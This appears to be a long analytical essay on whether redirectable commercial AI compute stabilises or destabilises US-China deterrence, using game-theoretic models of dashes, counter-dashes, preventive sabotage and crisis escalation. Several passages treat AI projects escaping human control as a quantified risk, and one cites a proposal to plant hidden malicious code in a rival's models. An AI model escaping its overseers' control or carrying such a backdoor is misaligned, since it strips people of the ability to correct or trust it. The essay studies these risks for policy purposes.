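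This conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for a state at its rival's mercy. The paper elsewhere calls this a worst-case outcome, but 0 is only slightly worse than the payoff of a race. If the payoff is changed to −50, a state needs to be 86 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Latent compute could help here, because a state that can counter-dash is less likely to end up at its rival's mercy if the rival dashes after all.

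Katzke and Futerman don't make this argument. They expect others to notice a superintelligence project because it would need massive new data centres. Latent compute weakens that argument, because a dash on existing chips might not need new data centres.

### Does a second dash make everyone less safe?

The threat of a counter-dash may not deter a dash, because carrying it out could nearly double the danger. If each project has an independent 20 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 36 percent with two projects. A rival that understood this might prefer to come second rather than start another dangerous project, and a dasher that expected this would have little reason to fear a counter-dash.

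The RAND model can't represent the objection because the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. Adding an extra cost when a second country accelerates can change the results. In the example with A at 100 and x at 0.2, a country gains 24 by accelerating in response to its rival. If responding adds more than 24 to the cost, the country does better to give way. With c at 10, the countries would then be in a game of chicken, in which each wants to commit to a dash before the other does, and latent compute would not deter either of them.

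Gan's payoffs include the extra risk from a second project. In the main example, a country gains 1 from surviving and a further 4 from sole strategic control, or an expected 2 if both countries race. The risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if one country advances and 40 percent if both do. Active development reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A country that catches its rival advancing can restart development, which is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0, or keep waiting, which is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Restarting is worth more, so the threat to do so is credible. Waiting would be better if the risk with two projects were above about 53 percent.

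In the takeoff scenario that Gan uses elsewhere, a race from the start of a pause carries an 80 percent risk. At that risk, the leader would rather wait than respond to a breakout by racing, so no amount of monitoring can deter one. The leader's threat to race becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause have made a race more survivable. In a milder version with a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the first day.

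A defender of the counter-dash could reply that the shared danger restrains the dasher too. With the payoffs in the main example, a government gains from an unanswered dash only if it estimates the risk of catastrophe at below 34 percent. Above that, it would hold back even without a threat. If the two projects' risks are independent, the rival's threat to answer stays credible until each project's risk reaches about 36 percent, so the threat is available wherever it is needed, but by a margin of only about two percentage points.

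I find the logic of this reply fairly persuasive, but the reply depends on payoffs that no evidence supports. If governments valued strategic control at 2 instead of 4, then between about 15 and 20 percent, a dash would be tempting but not worth answering.

Haste could also make two competing projects much more dangerous than their independent risks imply. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes how a lab that resumes after a pause progresses faster because its compute has kept growing. If danger rises more than in proportion to speed, catching up this way could add risk. A counter-dash using a large latent stock would be a similar sprint, so one that was more effective as a threat might also be more dangerous to carry out.

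The shared danger also restrains only governments that believe in it. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. Because it considers the two outcomes equally bad, that government would go ahead.

Governments that think control is easy are the most likely to dash, and their rivals may be much more worried about control. With Gan's payoffs, a rival that put the risk of each project at 40 percent would value waiting at 0.40 and a counter-dash at only 0.28. It would not dash in response, but it would still have a strong reason to sabotage the first government's project.

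## Does latent compute invite preventive sabotage?

Latent compute gives rivals a motive for preventive sabotage, because a state with a large stock of chips cannot prove that it will never use them to race to superintelligence. That motive will often be too weak to justify an attack. In a model published in 2026, a country could lose most of its chips in the last year before superintelligence and still get there no more than three years late. A delay that short makes a late attack look unattractive, but it also gives a worried government a reason to attack early, while its rival's stock is still small.

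### Why a promise not to dash is hard to believe

James Fearon described the underlying problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), thirty years before he wrote about AGI. He asked why states fight when a settlement could spare both sides the losses of war. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A rising state may offer generous terms to avoid a war now, but nothing will hold it to those terms once it is strong. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several apparently different causes of war share this structure, and that the danger comes from large, fast shifts in power.

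Suppose two states dispute something worth 10 this year and 90 over all later years. Each would lose 10 by fighting a war, and the winner would take everything. The declining state would win a war 70 percent of the time this year but only 20 percent of the time next year. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to the declining state and 20 to the rising one, so both would prefer a peaceful 65–35 split. But next year the rising state could get 0.8 × 90 − 10 = 62 by fighting, so it would then concede at most 28. Even if the rising state gave up the whole 10 this year, the declining state could expect at most 38 from peace, so it attacks.

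If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 70 to 60 percent, the rising state could get only 26 by fighting next year and might concede as much as 64. The declining state could then hope for up to 74 by waiting, which would make a settlement possible.

Latent compute could cause the fast kind of shift. A government with ten million chips serving customers could sincerely promise to leave them there. But if it can redirect them in a month, its rivals have to worry that it will change its mind or that a later government will break the promise. Promises between states often hold because the victim of a breach can retaliate, but a state that had broken its promise by building superintelligence might no longer fear retaliation.

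The comparison with a rising power is imperfect, though. In that example, both states know that power will shift, whereas a stock of chips shifts it only if the owner decides to dash. AI companies could serve customers for decades without any government ordering a dash. The rival therefore has to weigh the harm it would probably suffer as a result of sabotage against a loss that may never come.

### A test for when sabotage pays

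A simple test makes this comparison explicit. Sabotage is attractive when

**s × q × v > k**

where s is the chance that the rival will dash, q is the chance that sabotage would prevent the dash, v is the loss that the saboteur would avoid, and k is the cost of sabotage, including any retaliation. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers below are only illustrative.

| Situation | s | q | v | s × q × v | k | Result |
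|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small latent stock | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 15 | 20 | Restraint |
| Larger stock that makes a dash easier | 0.6 | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 20 | Attack |
| Larger stock that also survives sabotage better | 0.6 | 0.2 | 100 | 12 | 20 | Restraint |
| Larger stock, but the saboteur could counter-dash | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50 | 15 | 20 | Restraint |
| Small stock, cheap covert sabotage | 0.3 | 0.2 | 100 | 6 | 5 | Attack |

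More latent compute can make an attack either more or less worthwhile. It makes a dash easier, which may raise s, but spare chips also let the owner carry on after losing some, which lowers q. With s at 0.6, the attack is worthwhile only if q is above one third.

A state's motive for sabotage also depends on its own compute, because a state that could answer a rival's dash with one of its own has less to lose. The United States has around seven times as much compute as China, so it is much better able to respond this way. China therefore has the higher v and the stronger motive for sabotage.

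The last row of the table may describe the most realistic scenario. A covert operation that usually fails can still be worth trying if it costs little and the victim may never find out who was responsible. So a government that would never bomb a data centre could still pay someone to put faults in the centre's software.

An important weakness of the test is that it assumes sabotage can only reduce the danger. Suppose the rival has a 30 percent chance of dashing for superintelligence, and any dash would succeed. An attack might convince the rival that it needs superintelligence for its own safety, raising the chance that it tries to 70 percent. Even if the damage made half of those attempts fail, the chance of a successful dash would rise from 30 to 35 percent, leaving the saboteur worse off even before any retaliation.

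### Who would attack whom?

In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios using a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive military action. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

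The test helps explain why this could be true. Before anyone has AGI, a government considering an attack has to guess whether its rival will build AGI, whether AGI would be decisive, and whether the attack would work. A state that already has AGI knows much more about what AGI can do and can safely assume that its rival wants it too. It may also have better means of sabotage and less fear of retaliation. If s is 0.9, q is 0.6 and k is 15, the attack is worthwhile even when v is only 30.

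If Burdette and Demelash are right, the case that latent compute stabilizes deterrence is weaker. As soon as one side's dash succeeds, its strongest temptation is to disable the loser's reserve of chips so that the loser can't make a counter-dash.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion about sabotage in general. It models the race between the United States and China as a series of games, starting with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In that game, both countries choose sabotage, even though mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth.

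Suppose each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each country then does better by sabotaging, whether it expects the other to cooperate (4 instead of 3) or to sabotage (1 instead of 0).

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might provide, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each makes the competition worse. In the example, wonder weapons might raise the payoff for sabotaging alone from 4 to 10.

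The result for repeated play is more surprising, because repetition could sustain restraint in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues. Sabotage may be different because it does lasting damage. A country that loses much of its compute in the first round is less able to punish the attacker in the second, so the threat of punishment is a weaker deterrent.

In the final version, Root adds risks that the two countries share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. In the example, if unilateral sabotage led to a reckless race that lowered each country's payoff by 2, the saboteur would get 2 instead of 4. Cooperation would then be stable as long as each side expected the other to cooperate.

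The two RAND works are more compatible than they first appear, because war can be unlikely while sabotage is common. Sabotage ranges from corrupting a dataset to launching a missile, and corrupting a dataset costs far less than a war. Most plausibly, latent compute will attract much hacking and infiltration but few open attacks.

### How much would the loser lose?

Much of the argument depends on v. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate over MAIM, breaks the argument into three claims that lead to two conclusions. The first is that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If Chinese leaders expected a smaller loss, they would have much less reason to risk a war over it.

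Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues gives reason to expect a smaller loss. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state would need either to destroy almost all the rival's weapons in one attack or build a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to provide either, because the tasks are extremely complex and nobody can test a solution against the real target. The rival can also respond with decoys, unpredictable movements, systems cut off from outside networks, and other ways of delivering a weapon. So even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade.

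If this lowers v from 100 to 40, the attack in the second row of the table would avoid an expected loss of only 12, less than its cost of 20. Fearon is more worried that AGI could help individuals and small groups to make weapons of mass destruction or to turn societies against themselves. Sabotaging a rival's data centres would do little to prevent this if the same capabilities spread by other routes.

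Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, support Fearon's point about testing. They think AI may make a first strike more capable, but that an attacker would still find it extremely hard to be nearly certain of success. Even a 95 percent effective strike, they think, would leave the stakes unchanged. Against a country with 300 warheads, it would leave 15.

On the other side, AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out that an attacker with a working missile defence may not need to destroy every weapon on the ground. If the defence stopped 80 percent of the 15 surviving warheads, three would get through. That would still be a catastrophe for the attacker, and most leaders would surely not risk it for an advantage. But three warheads are a smaller deterrent than 300, and the attacker might hope to threaten a strike without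 carrying it out.

Felix Choussat, who also built the model of sabotage discussed below, takes a position between these two. He thinks nuclear weapons probably give a state time to make its remaining forces harder to destroy, but a state without a comparable AI base would do this too slowly and eventually lose its deterrent. If he is right, the loss is large but not immediate, so a state that falls behind has some time to try negotiation, espionage or better nuclear forces before it considers an attack.

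Fearon has the stronger argument about the next few years. His argument is weaker for a superintelligence whose abilities nobody can predict, and the possibility that deterrence will slowly erode is enough to keep v well above zero.

Mueller, in the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, explains why this may not reassure anyone. Governments act on what they believe about AI, so the fear that a rival will soon be capable of a disarming first strike could motivate preventive action even if such a strike is technically impossible. In the test, a government uses its own estimates of all four quantities. If v is really 40 but a leader thinks it is 100, the leader attacks expecting a gain of 30, when the true figure is 12.

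Leaders could also make the opposite mistake and recognise the danger too late. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts that people will recognise superintelligence only slowly, especially if it does not resemble human intelligence. A government in this position would have less reason to sabotage rivals early, but it might panic once it understood how far behind it was.

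Sarah Kreps argues in the volume that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states can easily misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is itself dangerous because hurried competitors neglect safety and security. Latent compute could prolong the uncertainty that worries Kreps, because a country can hold a large stock of it for years without revealing whether it would ever dash. This uncertainty alone doesn't justify a race, which would also use up the time states need to make AI safe.

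### How long would an attack delay superintelligence?

Estimates of q had little support until spring 2026, when Choussat published a model of how much physically destroying compute would delay American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence. According to his AI Frontiers biography, Choussat now works at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. He had worked on compute-based deterrence in earlier research fellowships, and he notes that the study does not represent the Center's views.

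The model starts with a target, the amount of "effective compute" needed to train a superintelligent AI. Effective compute increases with better algorithms as well as more chips.

Choussat then projects how quickly each country would reach the target without an attack. He takes the growth of the world's compute from an existing forecast and the pace of algorithmic progress from a model by the AI Futures Project. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute, but its share falls to 9 percent by the date of the attack, because he assumes that the United States will partly close off legal imports, smuggling and remote access. Finally, he removes some of a country's compute and measures how much later it reaches the target. The main results are as follows:

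| What the attacker destroys | Effect on the target date |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90 percent of installed compute, once | Very little delay |
| The means of producing new chips | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Both | A similar peak delay, but the attack stays effective for longer |
| Both, followed by 90 percent of all new compute every month | Much the longest delay |

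Destroying existing chips achieves little because countries are adding new ones so quickly. Suppose a country's stock grows 2.6-fold each year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for the world, and an attack destroys 90 percent of it. If the country kept installing chips as planned, it would return to its old total in about eight months. After two years, its stock would be only 13 percent smaller than it would have been without the attack. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, its research would then be about 7 percent slower.

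Attacking chip production works better because most of the compute that a country will use for superintelligence may not exist yet. This advantage disappears as the country approaches its target, since by then it has installed most of the chips it needs. An attack during the last year of development did not cause a delay of more than three years in any of the scenarios. Across all the scenarios, Choussat suggests assuming that physical attacks cause a delay of very roughly one to five years.

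The victim can also make better use of the chips it has left. In one version of the model, the government gives the leading AI company nine-tenths of all surviving and newly built compute, and the company uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels out the effect of the combined attack on chips and chip production. After a more limited attack, the leading company can end up with more compute for research than it would have had without an attack.

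The figures for American compute at the end of 2025 show how this could happen. The United States had 9 to 12 million H100-equivalents running, while OpenAI, the largest user among the leading developers, used about 0.85 million for research. If an attack had destroyed 90 percent of the American stock at random and the government had given OpenAI nine-tenths of the rest, it would have had 0.8 to 1.1 million for research, about as many as before. If the attack had destroyed only half, OpenAI would have had about five or six times as many as before.

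A large commercial sector therefore gives a country's leading AI project a lot of protection. The same chips that worry a rival can replace those the project loses, as long as their owner is willing to take them away from customers.

There are several reasons to treat these results cautiously:

- The model assumes that the victim keeps building at the planned pace. Choussat himself expects an attack to frighten investors and insurers, so the government might have to pay for new data centres.
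- It assumes that AI can greatly speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues found that the evidence so far is against a self-sustaining acceleration. If algorithms improve more slowly, lost chips matter more and the delays should be longer.
- Centralizing compute may be harder than the model suggests, because developers would have to move their work between different kinds of chips and across scattered sites.
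- The model covers only compute. An attack could also disrupt electricity supplies or make key researchers unwilling to stay.
- It leaves out cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, which MAIM's proponents expect to do most of the work.

The first and third limits suggest the model understates the damage a physical attack would do. The broad conclusion still seems sound for a rich country determined to continue, because fast growth and a large commercial reserve would both help it.

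### Why replaceable chips make early attacks more tempting

The model weakens the case for a late attack. By the time a government has good evidence that its rival is close to superintelligence, destroying compute would delay the rival by a few years at most. If each year of delay is worth 10 to the government and s is 0.6, a three-year delay is worth 0.6 × 3 × 10 = 18, which is less than a cost of 20.

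Choussat adds that the years gained this way would be worth less than ordinary years. The victim would be more hostile and would probably move its work into secret, protected sites under military control. If the victim won the race anyway, it would be unlikely to treat the attacker generously. The extra time would also be less useful for safety research if a frightened government spent it looking for ways to defeat the next attack.

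However, the same results strengthen the case for attacking early. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival will dash in two years, and that sabotage now would prevent this 70 percent of the time. If the government would lose 100 from a dash (v) and 20 from attacking (k), attacking now reduces its expected loss from a dash by 21, for a net gain of 1.

If the government waits, it may find out whether the dash is coming. Suppose it will know for certain in two years, and sabotage will work just as well then. Waiting is much better, because the government attacks only in the 30 percent of cases where the dash is coming. It gains 70 − 20 = 50 in each of those, or an average of 15 across all cases. But if the rival's growing stock will have cut the chance of success to 20 percent by then, a late attack brings no net gain, and the government does slightly better by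 attacking now.

A rival therefore has good reason to wait only if it expects to have a useful response later. In the example, a late success rate of 30 percent would make waiting worth 3, enough to make restraint the better choice again. This is another version of the commitment problem, because the rival fears both a dash and losing the ability to stop one.

A government that attacked early would have to act on poor evidence. Choussat points out that the most effective attacks would come when there was least to justify them. A cabinet seems very unlikely to approve an attack on another country's chip factories just because they might contribute to a project nobody has started. Israel attacked reactors in Iraq and Syria before they were operating, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

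China would also find an early attack especially difficult, even though it has more to fear from a dash than the United States does. It would need to destroy far more than the United States would, with armed forces that are less able to operate far from home. It depends on imported and smuggled Nvidia chips, so damaging the American supply chain would damage its own. American retaliation could also leave it further behind. For these reasons, Choussat considers a pre-emptive Chinese strike almost infeasible.

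The same is not true of every country. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Choussat similarly raises the possibility that a nuclear power with no AI infrastructure of its own might try to improve its bargaining position by threatening both American and Chinese projects. Such a state has no stock of chips to counter-dash with and would lose little if chip production collapsed. Equal American and Chinese stocks might therefore keep those two countries from attacking each other but still alarm other countries.

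### The debate over MAIM

MAIM's critics mostly doubt that threats of sabotage would produce a stable standoff. Some of their objections apply more strongly to latent compute, and others apply less strongly.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, by RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, is one of the main critiques. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, one of its objections is that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state from continuing its AI project. The state would lose the project whether it stopped voluntarily or was sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

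Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage can be useful even against a state determined to continue its project. The state would have to protect the project with money it could otherwise spend on research. Threats tied to the riskiest methods, especially fully automated AI research, could push it towards safer ones. If it ignored several rounds of milder sabotage, other states would have good evidence of its intentions.

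The RAND objection is weaker for latent compute than for a project that exists only to build superintelligence. A country that doesn't dash keeps its chips and the income from its customers, whereas a country that suffers a physical attack may lose both. If the chips earn 30 in commercial use, their owner stands to lose 30 that a dedicated project would not have. But this discourages a dash only if holding back protects the chips. If the rival might attack them anyway while they are serving customers, the owner gains less by holding back, and the threat of sabotage starts to encourage a dash.

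Rehman and colleagues also object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence. Self-defence is a reasonable justification for sabotaging an actual bid, but a poor one for sabotaging data centres that are still running chatbots, because their owner has not yet made a bid.

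The RAND critique also warns that states might sabotage prematurely because of poor intelligence about a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen but attribute it to the race for superintelligence, which would create the same fears without MAIM. They argue that an agreed escalation ladder, talks about red lines and mutual inspection would make mistakes less likely. The fears would probably exist anyway, but a government that has built the means of sabotage and announced when it will use them may find it easier to act on a mistaken report.

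Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence in more detail. They think nuclear deterrence works because an attack is unmistakable and visible in time to respond, the victim knows who launched it, and the victim's own weapons would survive and get through. Nuclear weapons are also unlikely to launch themselves, and each side understands that the other would retaliate. They find that AI development lacks, or may lack, most of these features. For example, it has no equivalent of a missile launch, so a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war.

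Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection rests on the wrong standard for MAIM, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They add that nuclear deterrence itself has survived departures from its textbook assumptions.

Defenders of MAIM point out that it already draws a red line at fully automated AI research, and add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be.

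The reply about retaliation is persuasive, but the reply about red lines works less well for latent compute. The forbidden use would begin on chips the owner already has, so an attacker that waits for clear evidence might get it too late. If it instead attacks based on the number of chips, it is enforcing a much stricter red line than the one MAIM's proponents announced.

Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* distinguishes deterrence, which tries to preserve the status quo, from compellence, which tries to make someone change what they are already doing. A threat against automated research is deterrence as long as nobody has begun that research. A threat meant to stop a country from accumulating chips is compellence, because the United States and China are already accumulating them. This helps explain why the stricter line would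 be hard to enforce, since either government would have to back down in public to comply.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that states would carry out the threats. Most governments regard training AI as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a Chinese government considering sabotage might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. An attacker could not be confident of success either, since the victim might rebuild its data centres or move its work elsewhere.

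Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change when circumstances do, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when much less is at stake. This argument is convincing about espionage and covert preparation, but it offers little evidence on whether a president would approve an open attack on a nuclear power.

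Choussat's results give each side some support on whether attacks would work. Early attacks on supply could cause real delays, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but a determined victim could recover from most late attacks, as Wildeford and Delaney suspect.

Analysts also disagree about whether any state would get far enough ahead to justify the risk of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that Chinese models have stayed within about six months of American ones and that China could probably steal a model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. If so, a rival could steal the leading model instead of sabotaging it. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggests that stealing a model's weights is arguably a form of MAIM attack, since it narrows the gap between the two states. A rival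 with enough latent compute to run a stolen model has less need for sabotage.

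## What would latent compute do in a crisis between the United States and China?

In a crisis, latent compute would probably push both governments towards sabotage and hurried protective measures more than towards a dash. A dash takes months, so starting one would do little to help a government that fears an attack this week. The bigger danger is that one side mistakes the other's business decisions or precautions for a dash and acts on that mistake. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they had not finished doing so by mid-November.

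### The fear of being second

Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how two sides that want peace can end up fighting. An armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be glad for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and may shoot first to save himself. The householder can guess this, which gives him a reason to shoot sooner. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

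Neither man wants anything from the other, but each has a reason to shoot if he believes that the other might shoot and that shooting first is better than being shot. The fear is worse when the first shot is likely to decide the fight and when neither has time to find out what the other intends.

Missiles add use-it-or-lose-it pressure to this fear. A general who expects to lose his missiles in twenty minutes can fire them in ten, so the attack hits empty silos.

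### What it means to "use" chips

Unlike missiles, chips cannot be launched before an attack destroys them. If a government expects to lose its data centres on Friday and orders a dash on Monday, the chips will still be in the same buildings when the attack comes. If redirecting them takes 15 days, the new work will not have begun by then. The order would gain the government nothing and give its rival a stronger reason to attack.

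Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each day that the rival will destroy the chips. The chips then have an 82 percent chance of surviving ten days, but only a 30 percent chance of surviving a 60-day dash. If the dash alarms the rival and raises the daily risk to 5 percent, the chance of finishing it falls to about 5 percent. A dash is therefore a poor response for an owner who fears losing the chips, unless they expect a long crisis or have chips that are hard to hit.

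Other responses are faster. The owner can copy its best models to safer sites, since a model's weights are files, and can spread its work over more data centres. It can also attack first, either to disable the rival's chips or to disrupt the attack it expects. A cyberattack prepared months earlier might take effect within minutes. No other option works as quickly as fear can grow, so a crisis lasting days is likely to create pressure for sabotage and dispersal.

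An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that rivals will feel compelled to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI system to stop the other side from deploying one first, somewhat like firing a missile. This would be the most dangerous way to use compute, but it requires a nearly finished system, which a country whose chips are still running AI services for customers would not have.

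The pressure would therefore depend on how far each country had got toward AGI. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. It warns that the phases could blur together if nobody can tell when AGI has emerged. In that case, a government might not know whether its rival had only a stock of chips or a system it could launch.

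Governments may also fear that a rival has already begun a dash, but a dash is slow enough that they can check the evidence before starting a counter-dash. Each day spent checking adds only a day to the rival's lead. A president would probably have weeks to respond to a warning of a dash, compared with minutes for a warning of incoming missiles. This is a good reason to expect more stability than the nuclear comparison suggests, provided that the government's means of responding will still work in a few weeks.

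### A game of waiting and moving

A simple game shows how much each side has to trust the other. "Moving" here means starting a dash or sabotaging the rival's chips. The numbers are illustrative, and they show the payoff to one government:

| | Rival waits | Rival moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Government waits** | 10 | −20 |
| **Government moves** | 7 | −5 |

Both sides do best if both wait. If both move at once, the result is bad, but a side that waits while its rival moves faces disaster.

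If p is the chance that the rival will move, waiting is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, and moving is worth 7(1 − p) − 5p, or 7 − 12p. Waiting is better only if p is below 1/6, or about 17 percent. A government that is 80 percent sure its rival will not move would therefore still do better by moving.

If enough compute would survive an attack to cut the loss from 20 to 8, waiting is worth 10 − 18p and is better as long as p is below 1/2. If the loss were smaller than 5, waiting would be better no matter how likely the rival was to move.

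With the lower threshold, the kind of reasoning Schelling described can more easily lead one side to move first. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Beijing will move for reasons of its own. That is below the 17 percent threshold, so Washington waits. But it also thinks that, if Beijing has no such reasons, there is a 10 percent chance that it will move out of fear of Washington. The total is 19 percent, so Washington should move. Beijing can work this out too, and will then think Washington more dangerous. If the threshold were 50 percent, the same fears would fall well below it and both sides would wait.

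### How the game looks from Washington

The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, spread over many sites, so it could lose a lot of it and keep operating. Its loss from waiting too long is probably nearer to −8 than −20. But the same advantage makes moving first more attractive, because an American dash would be more likely to produce a lasting lead. If moving first against a waiting China is worth 9 to Washington instead of 7, its threshold falls from 50 to 25 percent.

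American officials may not feel much need to hurry if they believe China is far behind. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes China as "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks President Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions with China. But Bessent also said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which would be a reason to hurry if that lead seemed to be shrinking.

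In normal times, waiting helps the United States. If its stock of AI compute grows 2.6-fold in a year, as the world's has been doing, its research a year from now could move about 1.6 times as fast, even if research speed rises only with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model. A confrontation over Taiwan could reduce this benefit, because factories there make most of the world's advanced AI chips. If a blockade cut off new chips, most of the benefit would disappear, and the chips already installed would be ageing.

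A blockade would also make each installed chip harder to replace. Choussat's finding that destroying existing chips causes little delay depends on the victim continuing to install new ones. A country that lost 90 percent of its stock and could buy nothing would still have only 10 percent a year later. In the game, this could move Washington's loss from waiting too long from −8 back to −20, which would lower its threshold from 25 percent to about 6 percent. New factories in Arizona would soften the effect but could not quickly replace Taiwan's output.

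So Washington could face a form of use-it-or-lose-it pressure even if nobody threatened its data centres. Its advantage would be greatest on the first day of the blockade, and some officials would surely argue for using it before it declined. A blockade can last for months, so there might be time for a dash during the crisis, as there would not be if the danger were an attack within days.

### How the game looks from Beijing

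China would lose more than the United States by waiting too long, since it has too few chips to be confident of answering an American dash with its own. It would also gain less by dashing first, because in the earlier example the United States started 35 days late and still finished before China. If China moved first, it would therefore mainly do so through sabotage.

In his review of the MAIM debate, Delaney lists what China could do, from least to most extreme. It could hack training runs and data centres, or secretly pay American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables and damage power connections. It could also assassinate leading researchers, fire conventional missiles at data centres, or use nuclear weapons, including explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the country. The last of these would probably set American AI back by years but would also very likely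 start a nuclear war. Choussat considers even a conventional pre-emptive strike almost infeasible for China.

The remaining options are covert, and the United States might recover from them quickly. If sabotaging the United States while it waits is worth only 2 to Beijing instead of 7, Beijing does better by waiting as long as p is below about 35 percent. American resilience can therefore calm Beijing as well as Washington, because it makes striking first less useful. But covert sabotage may work better. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in American models, or just claim to have done so, which might make the United States hesitate to use those models for military work. If Chinese officials expected this to succeed, the payoff could return to 7 and the threshold to 17 percent.

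| Case | Moves first | Waits while rival moves | Waiting is better if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 7 | −20 | 17% |
| Much compute survives | 7 | −8 | 50% |
| Washington, normal chip supply | 9 | −8 | 25% |
| Washington, Taiwan blockaded | 9 | −20 | 6% |
| Beijing, sabotage does little | 2 | −20 | 35% |
| Beijing, sabotage works well | 7 | −20 | 17% |

In every row, each side gets 10 if both wait and −5 if both move. The percentages depend on the assumptions, but they suggest that the country with more compute is not necessarily more patient.

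China also has reasons to put p fairly high. The United States has sometimes overthrown governments it saw as a threat to its core interests, and Delaney expects Chinese leaders to doubt that it would leave them alone once it had overwhelming power. He thinks it might help a little if the United States promised not to use superintelligence this way, perhaps by writing the promise into the rules that govern the AI's behaviour, but that Washington may be reluctant to bind itself that firmly.

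Chinese officials' public statements are much calmer. President Xi Jinping told Trump in November that their countries should work together to keep AI "under human control", according to a state news agency report cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called talks on AI integral to a relationship of "strategic stability" in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), military analyst Song Zhongping warned that unintended incidents between the two navies could have wider consequences and recommended regular communication.

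These statements fit a government that wants to avoid a crisis, but they reveal little about how it would behave in one, since none of them covers what Beijing would do if it thought an American dash had begun.

### How likely is China to act?

Delaney considers a case in which the United States is heading for superintelligence alone. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power and, if China did expect this, a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. Together, these imply a 42 percent chance of effective Chinese action. He then gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war, which makes the chance of all three about 25 percent.

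The 42 percent is the chance that China would respond effectively to an American bid for superintelligence, so it is mainly a risk that Washington would face if it made that bid. The p in the game is the chance that China would attack while American data centres were still serving customers, which should be a good deal lower.

Delaney thinks fear of retaliation, or the hope of stealing American models, might hold China back. He also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. This scepticism would make China slower to panic about a stock of chips. But if the sceptics were wrong, Chinese leaders might realise the danger late and have to decide in a hurry.

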